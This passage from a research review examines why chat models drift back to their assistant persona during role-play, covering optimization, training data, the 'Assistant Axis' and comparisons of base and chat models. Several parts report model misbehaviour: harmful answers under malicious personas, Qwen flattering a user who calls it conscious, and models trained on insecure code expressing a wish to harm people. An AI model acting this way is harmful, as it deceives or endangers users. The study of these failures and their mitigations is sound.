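The strong-optimization view must therefore also assume that rewarding the assistant's voice on ordinary requests makes that voice more likely in long conversations with a persona. This is plausible, because the same network produces both kinds of reply and training on one can affect the other. But the formula doesn't imply it, and the early evidence is mixed. The wedding parties suggest that a strong pull can spread across many kinds of story. Janus also found that text-davinci-002 kept ending a comic story about a chatbot's lawyer in the same way, although OpenAI had probably not trained it on anything similar. But in the 2023 follow-up, davinci produced much the same ending, so that example doesn't clearly show an effect of post-training.

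Context could also weaken text-davinci-002's habits. It chose numbers much more evenly when the prompt looked like a Python session, and a few varied examples in the prompt could make its other answers more varied. A persona description followed by dozens of in-character replies might have the same effect, at least until the replies begin to sound like the assistant.

When training includes persona conversations, the effect of stronger optimization depends on which responses the reward favors. The persona description is part of the prompt, and a rater who has read it may well prefer a boastful recipe to a polite one. Stronger optimization would then help keep the model in character as Gaston, as in the last column of the table. The same reasoning applies to whole conversations, because *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that the formula holds for complete sequences of steps as well as for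 single outputs. A developer who scored entire dialogues on whether the model stayed in character to the end would be training toward a target in which in-character dialogues were exponentially more likely.

The strong-optimization view also has to explain why the reversion that Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured is gradual. If training multiplied the odds of the assistant's voice by a constant, the assistant should be as prominent in the first round as in the last. The explanation therefore has to include something that changes with the length of the conversation.

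A small change in the reference model could produce a large change in the trained model. Suppose the reference model uses the assistant's voice once in 10,000 replies at the start of a conversation and once in 100 replies after many rounds, perhaps because the persona description has less influence as the text grows. A user would barely notice the difference. With the multiplier of 148 from the example with β = 0.2, the trained model would use the assistant's voice in about 1.5% of its first replies and 60% of its late ones.

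This is probably the strongest version of the view, because it explains both the direction of the change and its gradual pace. It also makes two testable predictions: the reference model should show a weaker form of the same decline, and weakening the penalty while keeping the data fixed should make the decline steeper. If the reference model showed no decline, the multiplier would have nothing to amplify, and the assistant's reward advantage would itself have to grow as the conversation got longer. If the reference model had already been fine-tuned, finding a decline in it would not show whether the decline began in pretraining or in that earlier fine-tuning.

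## The view that uniform assistant data causes the pull

In the strong-optimization view, training multiplies an advantage that the assistant's voice already has. Proponents of the data view trace that advantage to the post-training data. They argue that these data contain essentially one speaker, and that a model trained on them no longer takes its character from the context. If they are right, even gentle training on such data would produce a model that returns to the assistant.

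### From many speakers to one

Kang and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the next utterance in a conversation:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

For the Socratic tutor, the symbols have these meanings:

- c is the context: the instruction to ask questions, the student's "Solve 3x + 7 = 22" and anything else said so far.
- u is a possible next utterance, such as "What could you do to both sides to get rid of the 7?"
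- z is the speaker, with a personality and goals, such as a patient tutor or someone reading from an answer key.
- p(z | c) is the probability of each speaker, given the context.
- p(u | c, z) is the probability that this speaker would produce this utterance.

The integral adds up the contributions of all possible speakers. Suppose there are only two, a tutor who replies with a question 95% of the time and a helper who does so 5% of the time. If the instruction makes the tutor 80% likely, the next reply is a question with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%. Once that reply is in the context, the tutor's probability rises to about 99% if the reply was a question. If it was "x is 5", the tutor's probability falls to 17%, and the chance that the following reply is a question falls to 21%. In an ideal mixture model, a character would therefore become more likely as in-character replies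 accumulated, although a single lapse could undo much of this.

According to Kang and colleagues, developers want predictable answers in a consistent voice, so assistant training makes the speaker's personality, which is part of z, "largely independent of c", the context. The context can still change the speaker's goals, so a chat model can ask questions when told to. But it does so as an assistant carrying out an instruction, and a run of good questions doesn't turn the speaker into a tutor.

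Several of the same researchers made this argument earlier in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang et al., 2026). They contrast the base model's "mixture of voices" with the chat model's "single voice", which they regard as intentional. A base model's changing speakers are useful for simulating a population but a nuisance in a product, so post-training fixes the model as a helpful agent and treats the user as a general user. They add that this process weakens negative human traits more than positive ones. If so, a bitter or incompetent character should be harder to maintain than a cheerful expert, though they did not test how long either would last.

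Like the strong-optimization view, the simplest version of this account does not explain why the decline that Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured is gradual. Its proponents can reply that the assistant is following an instruction to play Gaston, and that this instruction loses influence as the conversation grows. Uniform data would then explain why the model returns to the assistant persona, but not why the Gaston persona fades. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models lose track of a speaker's long-term intentions, so the fading of an instruction may not be specific to chat models.

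### Answers from a few teachers

The best argument for the data view is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both move a model toward the distribution of its training text. Pretraining text comes from millions of people, so the model learns a mixture of speakers. Fine-tuning on answers that all come from one speaker then moves the model toward that speaker alone. This argument doesn't depend on a reward or a penalty weight β.

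Many developers fine-tune on answers written by other language models, called teachers. A few teachers can supply millions of answers in much the same voice. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) suggest this is why one version of the open model Olmo 3, which learned from two teachers, lost so much variety during supervised fine-tuning. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites conflicting evidence from Liu, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

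The number of teachers is also only a rough guide to the number of voices, because one teacher could write convincingly as a hundred characters, and a hundred human contractors following the same style guide could all sound like the assistant. The relevant factor in the formula is whether the voice changes with the context.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

A second source of uniformity is the taste of the people who compare answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias, the tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They relate it to established findings in psychology, such as people's liking for things they have seen before. Their model of the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

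r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π₀ is the base model and ε is noise. Since a base model gives typical text a high probability, the second term measures familiarity. A positive α means that raters reward familiarity even when two answers are equally useful.

The main test in *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured each answer's typicality, meaning how probable it was under a base model, and tested whether this predicted which answer raters found more helpful. More typical answers were more likely to get the higher rating, with α, the estimated weight of typicality, at 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 for GLM 4.5. A difference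 of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of the higher rating by 42% to 47%. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

Although the answers were matched on correctness, the more typical one may also have been clearer or better organized, and raters could reasonably have found it more helpful for that reason. In a further check across five base models and four preference datasets, the models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. That check didn't match the answers on quality, and GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the datasets.

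If the bias is real, it strengthens the effect of a weak KL penalty. Substituting the reward above into the exponential formula for the optimum gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally useful answers, training thus raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. If the base model chose between two such answers 60% to 40%, the trained model would give the more common one 94% of the time. Typicality bias belongs partly to each view, because α comes from the raters' preferences and the developer sets β.

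That calculation probably overstates the effect on long answers. The researchers estimated α from the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the equivalent α is 200 times smaller, which lowers γ at β = 0.1 from 6.7 to about 1.03. At β = 0.01, γ would be about 1.3, still a noticeable sharpening. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also notes that some models are more varied than the human data they should match, so collapse is not inevitable.

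Typicality bias does not always favor the assistant either. The formula makes the base model's likely replies to a prompt even more likely, and after a description of Gaston those may well be boasts. The bias would produce the assistant's voice mainly where the assistant's reply is already likely, as with "Solve 3x + 7 = 22", because answers usually follow questions in ordinary text.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy. They asked a chat model for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. The probabilities may not cause the gain, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did no better than asking for all the answers at once. Either way, much of the variety was still in the model after post-training. If the same is true of speakers, the model can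 still produce the tutor, and the assistant is only its usual choice.

### The chat template as a cue

Developers usually wrap every message to a chat model in a template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Fine-tuning pairs nearly every assistant reply with the same markers. In the mixture formula, these markers are part of c and are almost perfect evidence that the speaker is the assistant.

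In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same tasks with the full template and as plain text, and measured how much the answers to each prompt differed in meaning or topic. The answers were more varied with plain text in 41 of 45 comparisons. For instance, when Llama-3-8B-Instruct continued short stories from one dataset, the average distance in meaning between its versions was 0.38 without the template and 0.19 with it, where 0 means that all the versions have the same meaning.

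The researchers also removed the template piece by piece. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout made answers only slightly more varied. Keeping only the words "user" and "assistant" helped more, but answers were still less varied than with no structure. The cue seems to be the general form of a conversation with an assistant, more than any particular marker. Telling a model within the template to be creative helped little on most tasks. On the same set of stories, with a smaller Llama model, it raised the score from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for plain text.

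Some of the extra variety could come from confusion, because a chat model isn't used to receiving plain text. To address this, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same instruction data with and without a template, and tested each version in the format it had learned. The version without a template gave more varied answers on eight of nine tasks, although the gain was small on some story tasks. Both versions scored 31% on following exact instructions. When the researchers removed the template from the version trained with it, its score fell to 16%, close to the base model's 18%. Removing the template therefore undid much of the effect of assistant training, as well as reducing the uniformity.

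This result only partly supports the data view. The two versions learned from the same answers, so the uniformity of those answers cannot explain the difference between them. A better version of the view is that post-training data pair one voice with one kind of context, which then triggers that voice. A custom persona normally operates inside the template, whose markers are repeated at each new turn. Over a hundred rounds, this repetition might outweigh a persona description that appears only once. This is a conjecture, because Yun and colleagues tested only single replies.

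### What role-play examples should change

Suppose a developer adds conversations to the training data in which the system prompt describes a character and every reply comes from that character. If the data view is right, these examples should restore the link between context and speaker, even if they make up a small share of the dataset. This is because the formula concerns the probability of a speaker given a context, so the relevant examples are those with a persona description. If only 2% of conversations have such a description but every reply in them stays in character, a model that fitted the data perfectly would always stay in character when given one.

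Real models do not fit their data so neatly, and the template experiments suggest one way the plan could fail. Yun and colleagues trained a model on a mix in which a third of the text had no template, and its answers inside the template were only slightly more varied than before. Teaching a model a range of voices through novels or plain transcripts may therefore do little to vary its persona in a chat window, so the role-play examples should use the same template as everything else.

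The length and authorship of the role-play conversations should matter too. A developer might ask a chat model to write them, but if that model drifts back to its assistant voice by turn 20, the data will contain the drift, and a model that learns the data well will reproduce it. The conversations should also include ordinary requests, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that a persona weakened faster during requests for recipes and travel plans than during interviews. A dataset of short exchanges about Gaston's childhood would teach a model to play Gaston at the start of an interview, which chat models can already do.

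### Can varied data still collapse?

The main objection is that varied data do little to prevent the pull under strong optimization. When β is low, the exponential formula gives nearly all the probability to a voice with a small reward advantage, so a model trained on many voices could still produce only one.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for a story 5,000 times each, using short prompts such as "Write a story". Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse". One of the four models belongs to the Olmo 3 family, so they also searched that family's post-training data. Those data include 78,958 stories, many of them fan fiction and some with crude or adult humor, and only 3,053 contain any of the 11 words. The sameness of the models' stories therefore did not come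 from uniform data.

The words became more common with each stage of training, appearing in 3.0% of the stories after supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% after DPO and 10.9% after reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steered the model away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving harmless characters such as the lighthouse keeper, but they did not test this by retraining a model.

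Collapse also occurs in simpler settings. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training eight random base models with right-or-wrong rewards. In every case, nearly all outputs became valid and nearly all variety disappeared, although the same kind of small model could have matched the intended distribution much more closely. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which in theory makes a model produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If changing only the algorithm can prevent collapse, the data cannot be the whole cause.

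A defender of the data view can answer that optimization needs something to amplify. On this view, the preference for the lighthouse or for the assistant's voice comes from the raters and the answers they compared. When rewards are equal and one answer still takes over, it is usually the one that earlier training data had already made more probable. This reply is reasonable, but Hamilton and Mimno's counts don't establish it. For DPO they counted only the accepted answers, so the higher share of lighthouses may mean that raters preferred them or that the models writing the candidate answers used them often. Comparing accepted with rejected stories would help decide between these explanations.

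The reply also makes the data view impossible to test if any preference in the data counts as uniformity, because every reward depends on data of some kind. To make a separate prediction, its supporters have to measure the variety of voices in the data before training and say how much reversion they expect.

### Predictions that separate the two views

An experiment could vary the data and the optimization pressure independently, starting from the same base model. In the uniform dataset, every reply would be in the assistant's voice. The varied dataset would add many long conversations in which the model stays in a persona, with raters slightly preferring the assistant's voice. The table shows how much reversion each view predicts in its simplest form.

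| Voices in the data | Optimization pressure | Uniform data cause the pull | Strong optimization causes the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Low | Strong reversion | Weak reversion |
| One | High | Strong reversion | Strong reversion |
| Many | Low | Weak reversion | Weak reversion |
| Many | High | Weak reversion | Strong reversion |

Comparing a base model with an ordinary chat model doesn't distinguish the explanations, because their predictions agree for a model with no post-training and for one like that in the second row. Researchers would need to test models trained lightly on one voice and models trained hard on many. They would also need to track reversion over many turns and compare it with a no-persona baseline.

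The views also differ on when reversion should appear and what should reduce it. If uniform data are the cause, most of the reversion should already be present after supervised fine-tuning on assistant answers, and replacing a few teachers with many varied ones should reduce it even with the same number of training steps. If strong optimization is the cause, reversion should grow mainly during preference training and reinforcement learning, and a larger β should reduce it even with the same data. A very long supervised fine-tuning run would make this test harder to interpret, because it also applies strong optimization pressure.

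Removing the chat template would not show which view is right. Developers usually use the template in both fine-tuning and preference training, so either could have tied the assistant's voice to it.

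## The view that the assistant is inherited from pretraining and loosely held

On a third view, most of the assistant's character already existed in the base model as a group of helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches. The two previous explanations trace the assistant's dominance to post-training. On this view, post-training made those types the model's default but holds the model to them only loosely, so how long Gaston lasts would depend heavily on what the user talks about.

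The main evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who measured the internal activity of three chat models as the models played characters and held conversations. They released the study in January 2026 and presented it later that year at ICML, a machine learning conference.

### Turning characters into directions

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a model's activations differ consistently between writing as a pirate and writing as an accountant, that difference is a direction in the space, and researchers can measure how far along it any reply lies.

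Lu and colleagues mapped such directions in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to create 275 roles, ranging from "editor" to "ghost", with five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the models answered the same 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model then separated answers that fully played the role from those in which the model still called itself an AI. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over each group with at least ten answers. A role could therefore produce two vectors, and each model ended up with between 377 and 463.

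They next applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The roles fell in much the same order along the leading direction in all three models, with ghosts, bards and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The researchers had also recorded answers from each model as itself, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". These answers were not used to find the directions, yet they fell only about 3% of the full range from the consultant end. On the other leading directions, they fell much closer to the middle.

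The Assistant Axis itself comes from a simple subtraction:

v = (average activations of the default assistant) − (average of all fully played roles).

The vector v points from the average character toward the assistant. At the middle layer of each model, the cosine similarity between v and the leading component was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto v.

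The subtraction would give some direction for any default, so the important finding is that this direction closely matches the leading component. That match may depend partly on the choice of roles, since a list with fewer roles like ghost and leviathan could have had a different main direction. The analysis also included answers in which the model still called itself an AI, which may have helped make similarity to the assistant the largest difference. In ordinary chat replies, the persona components together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the reply.

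### What steering does

To test whether the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues steered models by adding a multiple of v to their activations at every token. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. A chat model given one of these roles usually takes on the job but still identifies itself as an AI. When they told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant, it gave its name as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and with stronger steering it called itself C-17 and described praying to the god of the code.

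All three models became more likely to give up their assistant identity, though they differed in what replaced it.

| Model | Components needed for 70% of the variation among roles | Usual result of steering away | Traits closest to the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | Nonhuman characters, then mystical prose | Calm, methodical |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | Humans with invented life stories | Pensive, educational |
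| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | Human and nonhuman characters about equally, then mystical prose | Strategic, patient |

Without steering, a system prompt describing a malicious character raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5–4.5% to 65–89%, depending on the model. Steering toward the assistant lowered that rate significantly. Usually the model still answered, but with something harmless. For example, when a model playing an eco-extremist was asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested organizing boycotts.

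The researchers also developed a milder intervention, activation capping, which acts only when a model strays too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h stands for the activations, ⟨h, v⟩ for their position on the axis and τ for the lowest position allowed. With v scaled to length 1 and τ = 5, a position of 3 would rise to 5 and a position of 7 would stay the same. Capping the activations in several layers of Qwen and Llama at once cut harmful answers to the malicious personas by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

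These experiments support the claim that post-training ties models only loosely to their default persona, at least at the start of a conversation, since a single prompt could move them far from it. They don't show how long a model stays away from that default, because the questions about identity came right after the role prompt, when Gaston is also still in character.

### Signs of the axis before post-training

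Lu and colleagues looked for the axis in base models in two ways. First, they gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the chat version's role-play answers as text and repeated the analysis on its activations. The first three components closely matched those of the chat model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The vectors for individual roles matched even more closely, at above 0.99. But the figures for the components are probably more informative, because a language model's average activations often have a large part in common whatever the text.

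In the other test, the researchers took the axis from a chat model and steered its base version along it. They had the base model complete sentences that began with openings such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 continuations for each opening and steering strength from the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Steering toward the assistant produced more therapists, consultants and similar helpers, and fewer speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

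Lu and colleagues infer from this that the axis mainly reflects helpful, harmless human characters from pretraining, and that post-training later added associations such as being an AI. This is plausible, but in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, unlike Llama 3.3, the default assistant did not fall at one end of the leading component. The main difference among characters is therefore not always how much they resemble the assistant, even in models from one family. In the more cautious abstract of the ICML version, Lu and colleagues no longer describe the axis as the leading component or mention pretrained models.

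### A shared direction without a shared pull

The pull toward the assistant may not come from pretraining, even if the axis does. A direction only shows that a model represents a difference. For example, a base model can presumably distinguish formal from informal English, and its activations may differ along a direction for formality, but it can continue a slangy text without making it formal.

The Gemma comparison does not settle this question because both versions processed the same text, whereas a base model and an assistant differ mainly in the text they produce. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so two models could share a direction even if the same prompt moved one much further along it.

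Steering the base models along this direction changes their output, but the researchers had to apply that steering. Without it, a base model can complete "My job is to" as an estate agent, a pastor or a nurse, so it has no obvious default speaker to return to. Post-training could have created that default, and any tendency to return to it, using a direction the model already had.

To show that the pull itself comes from pretraining, researchers would need to start a base model in character, continue the conversation and record its position on the axis after every turn. A drift toward the helpful end would suggest that the pull is inherited. If the base model stayed near its starting point while the chat version moved toward the assistant, only the chat version would have the pull, even though both models have the same direction.

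### Where conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues recorded positions of this kind in chat models without a custom persona. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 played the user. The four kinds of conversation were coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Each chat model held 100 conversations of each kind with each simulated user, and each conversation lasted up to 15 turns.

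The models stayed close to the assistant in coding conversations and mostly in writing conversations, although Gemma moved away somewhat, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. Therapy and philosophy conversations moved all three models away from the assistant, whichever model played the user. In one conversation, a user insisted that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged at first but eventually called the user a pioneer. When the researchers replayed the same messages with activation capping, Qwen gave more measured replies.

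To find out which messages caused the movement, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The summaries explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply.

Replies to requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions tended to be near the assistant persona. The replies furthest from it followed emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests for a specific authorial voice. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

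Part of the gap between the two R² values follows from how conversations work, so the gap is weaker evidence against a steady pull than it looks. Suppose every therapy message puts a model at 2 on the axis and every coding message puts it at 10. The latest message then predicts the model's position exactly, but not how far the model moved. A therapy message brings a change of −8 if the user has just switched from coding, and zero if the conversation was already about therapy. Since most conversations stay on one topic, position is much easier to predict from the message than change is.

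The latest message also carries information about the conversation before it. A user who writes "I will never talk to anyone else again" has probably been confiding in the model for some time. Separating the effect of the message from the effect of the history requires comparing replies to the same message after different conversations. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did this with their test questions and found that the history affected the replies.

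### Is the assistant an attractor?

An attractor is a state that a system tends to return to after a disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the lowest point of a bowl. The therapy and philosophy results show that the assistant is not an attractor in every conversation. The models in those conversations began as the assistant and moved away from it, even though nobody told them to be anyone else.

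Lu and colleagues nevertheless use the phrase "an Assistant attractor" for one conversation in which Qwen returned to the assistant persona. The user's first message told Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading, which moved it far from that persona. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while ordinary requests, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After enough explanations, Qwen was in the assistant's usual range again. It had answered every earlier unethical question, but when the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs.

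This is the closest Lu and colleagues come to measuring reversion, but it is a single example, and the user's requests caused much of Qwen's return to the assistant. An attractor in the strict sense would also bring Qwen back after messages that favored neither the broker nor the assistant.

The return of custom personas to the assistant and the departure of default models from it can both occur if each kind of conversation has its own resting position. As a rough sketch, let p be a model's position on the axis, let m be the position that the current kind of message favors and let k be the share of the remaining distance that the model covers in one turn:

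p(next) = p + k(m − p).

Gaston starts far from the assistant, and recipe requests favor a position near the assistant, so p moves toward it. When a model with no persona talks to a user in distress, p starts near the assistant and moves away, because the user's distress favors a position further from it. Both shifts follow the same rule, and neither requires a pull toward the assistant in every conversation.

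The sketch also fits the finding that characters fade faster during practical tasks than during interviews, but it can't explain the whole decline. If the latest message mostly determined the position, k would be close to 1 and Gaston would reach his resting position within a few turns. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw changes over dozens of rounds, even in interviews, so something must also shift m toward the assistant as the conversation grows, perhaps because the persona description loses influence. A general pull toward the assistant could have the same effect.

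Practical requests tend to lead a chat model to the assistant persona, so "attractor" is a reasonable description in those cases, but the evidence does not support it for every conversation. When a persona breaks down, the model also may not return to the assistant. Marks and colleagues mention that asking a chatbot to repeat one word many times can make it produce text that resembles its pretraining data and has no particular voice.

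The axis is also a poor guide to some personas. It measures how far the model is from the assistant but doesn't identify which character it is playing. In Qwen, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. In Llama 3.3 70B, "tutor" was among the roles closest to the assistant's end of the leading component, so a model that stops acting as a Socratic tutor and starts giving away answers might barely move on the axis.

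### Post-training as evidence about a character

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, is a general account of how post-training could select an existing character. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, co-wrote both this work and the Assistant Axis study, which is one of the main pieces of evidence for the theory, so the two are not fully independent.

In the formal statement by Marks and colleagues, pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the assistant in a dialogue. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, with a prompt x and an answer y, counts as evidence about which hypothesis is right. Written as Bayes' rule for a persona z, this becomes

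P(z | training) ∝ P(z) · P(y₁ | x₁, z) · P(y₂ | x₂, z) · …

Personas that would have given the trained answers gain probability, and the others lose it. The result is still a range of possible assistants, and the conversation supplies further evidence about which one is speaking. The theory differs most on this point from the data view, in which assistant training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context. The movement in therapy and philosophy conversations favors Marks and colleagues here, because the context changed far more than the model's task.

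The theory's best support comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can start expressing a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that such code is evidence of a malicious or subversive author, so training on it makes that kind of character more likely. The broad change disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then only evidence of following instructions. They compare the two cases to a child who is praised for bullying and learns to bully, and a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act.

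Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter post about the theory, adds that human-like behavior "appears to be the default" and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like. This supports the claim that the assistant draws on human characters, but it doesn't explain why a model playing Gaston would return to the assistant persona, since Gaston is human-like too.

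### What more post-training would do

Marks and colleagues do not predict how long a custom persona should last, but one reading of their theory supports the strong-optimization view's prediction that more post-training strengthens the pull toward the default persona. Suppose post-training makes a polite helper 1,000 times as likely as a braggart in ordinary chats. A description of Gaston must then provide evidence worth more than a factor of 1,000 to make the braggart the more likely speaker. If further training of the same kind raises the factor to a million, the description must provide much stronger evidence, and a few polite replies could more easily make the helper the more likely speaker again.

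The result changes if the extra training includes role-play. When a prompt asks for Gaston, a boastful answer is evidence that the assistant is good at acting, just as insecure code written on request is evidence that it follows instructions. More training of that kind should help the model keep playing Gaston for longer. The persona selection model therefore makes no single prediction about the effect of more post-training, because the effect depends on what the examples imply about the character who would write them.

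Some evidence suggests that the assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The user would ask a probability question if it landed heads and request a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. Continuing the user's sentence, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 such tests, it favored the outcome that led to the task it normally prefers, while its base model was typically close to even.

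One proposed explanation is "persona leakage", in which post-training strengthens the assistant's traits in everything the model writes, possibly including the lines of other characters. Gaston might then have some of the assistant's preferences from his first line. The experiment compares one model family before and after post-training, which the Assistant Axis study mostly doesn't do, and the result suggests that at least some of the assistant's influence comes from post-training. However, it measures a preference in a single continuation, not a return to the assistant persona over many turns.

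The theory may apply less well as post-training grows. It assumes that post-training mostly brings out what the base model already knows. Marks and colleagues expect a massive increase in post-training to weaken that assumption, because models would have more opportunity to learn new behavior from scratch. Developers scaled up post-training substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not found the theory less useful over that period, but they are unsure whether that will continue.

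The Assistant Axis results can't settle this question. Lu and colleagues describe their models as having no reasoning training, and they turned off Qwen's thinking mode and tested no frontier model. Repeating the Gemma comparison on a model with far more reinforcement learning would show whether the directions from pretraining are still present after that training, but not whether the pull toward the assistant persona gets stronger.

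## Do base models keep a persona better than chat models?

If post-training creates the pull toward the assistant, a base model playing Gaston should stay in character longer than the chat model made from it. Several teams have compared such pairs, usually because they want language models to stand in for people in surveys, psychology experiments and tests of chatbots. They mostly measure realism (how closely a model's output resembles what people say or do) or diversity (how much its answers to the same prompt differ). Neither measures persistence, since a model could sound human throughout a conversation but like a different person by turn 20.

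### Predicting what people do

The largest comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), measures realism. The researchers assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript records everything one participant read and answered in a session. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to the participant's actual response.

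In almost every pair, the post-trained model predicted people less accurately than its base model. The average loss in standard deviations (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to process images. All three are below 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect.

In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people. The strong-optimization view would predict a growing gap if each generation went through more post-training. But the developer also changed the data and methods between generations, and Binz and colleagues did not measure how much post-training each model received.

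Post-trained models give more predictable answers, and this alone could lower their scores, because people's choices are noisy. To check this, Binz and colleagues also counted how often a model's most likely answer matched the participant's. Sharpening a distribution, as typicality bias does in the formula of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't change which answer is most likely, so it could not by itself have lowered this count. The count fell, so post-training must also have changed which answer was most likely. The losses were largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's rules of thumb and typical mistakes from text, and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

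Further training can also make a model more human-like. The same study tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of these data, and found that it predicted people's behavior better on experiments outside its training set (d = 0.28). Like the role-play examples discussed earlier, this result suggests that the content of the additional training determines whether a model becomes more or less human-like.

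The researchers also used Psych-201 to test persona descriptions. They put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. The interview changed prediction accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, with no real difference between base and chat models. One reason may be that the transcript already contained the participant's earlier choices, which probably reveal more about that person than age or nationality. The test doesn't support the idea that base models make better use of a description, though it doesn't show that they ignore personas.

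### Predicting what people say

Playing a persona involves talking as well as making choices, so a conversation test is closer to the case of Gaston. Kang and colleagues took real dialogues, removed one person's turn and had models write it eight times. Their sources included Reddit threads, chatbot logs, and conversations about planning trips or booking restaurants. Base models just continued the transcript, while chat models also received an instruction to continue as the user. The table shows the Reddit results for the three largest pairs.

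| Model | Perplexity on people's replies | Perplexity on its own replies | MAUVE | Distinct replies out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B, instruct | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruct | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

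Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so a low value means the text was easy for the model to predict. MAUVE compares a set of model replies with a set of human ones, and a value of 1 means the two sets are statistically indistinguishable. These columns measure realism, while the last column measures diversity by estimating how many of the eight replies differ in meaning.

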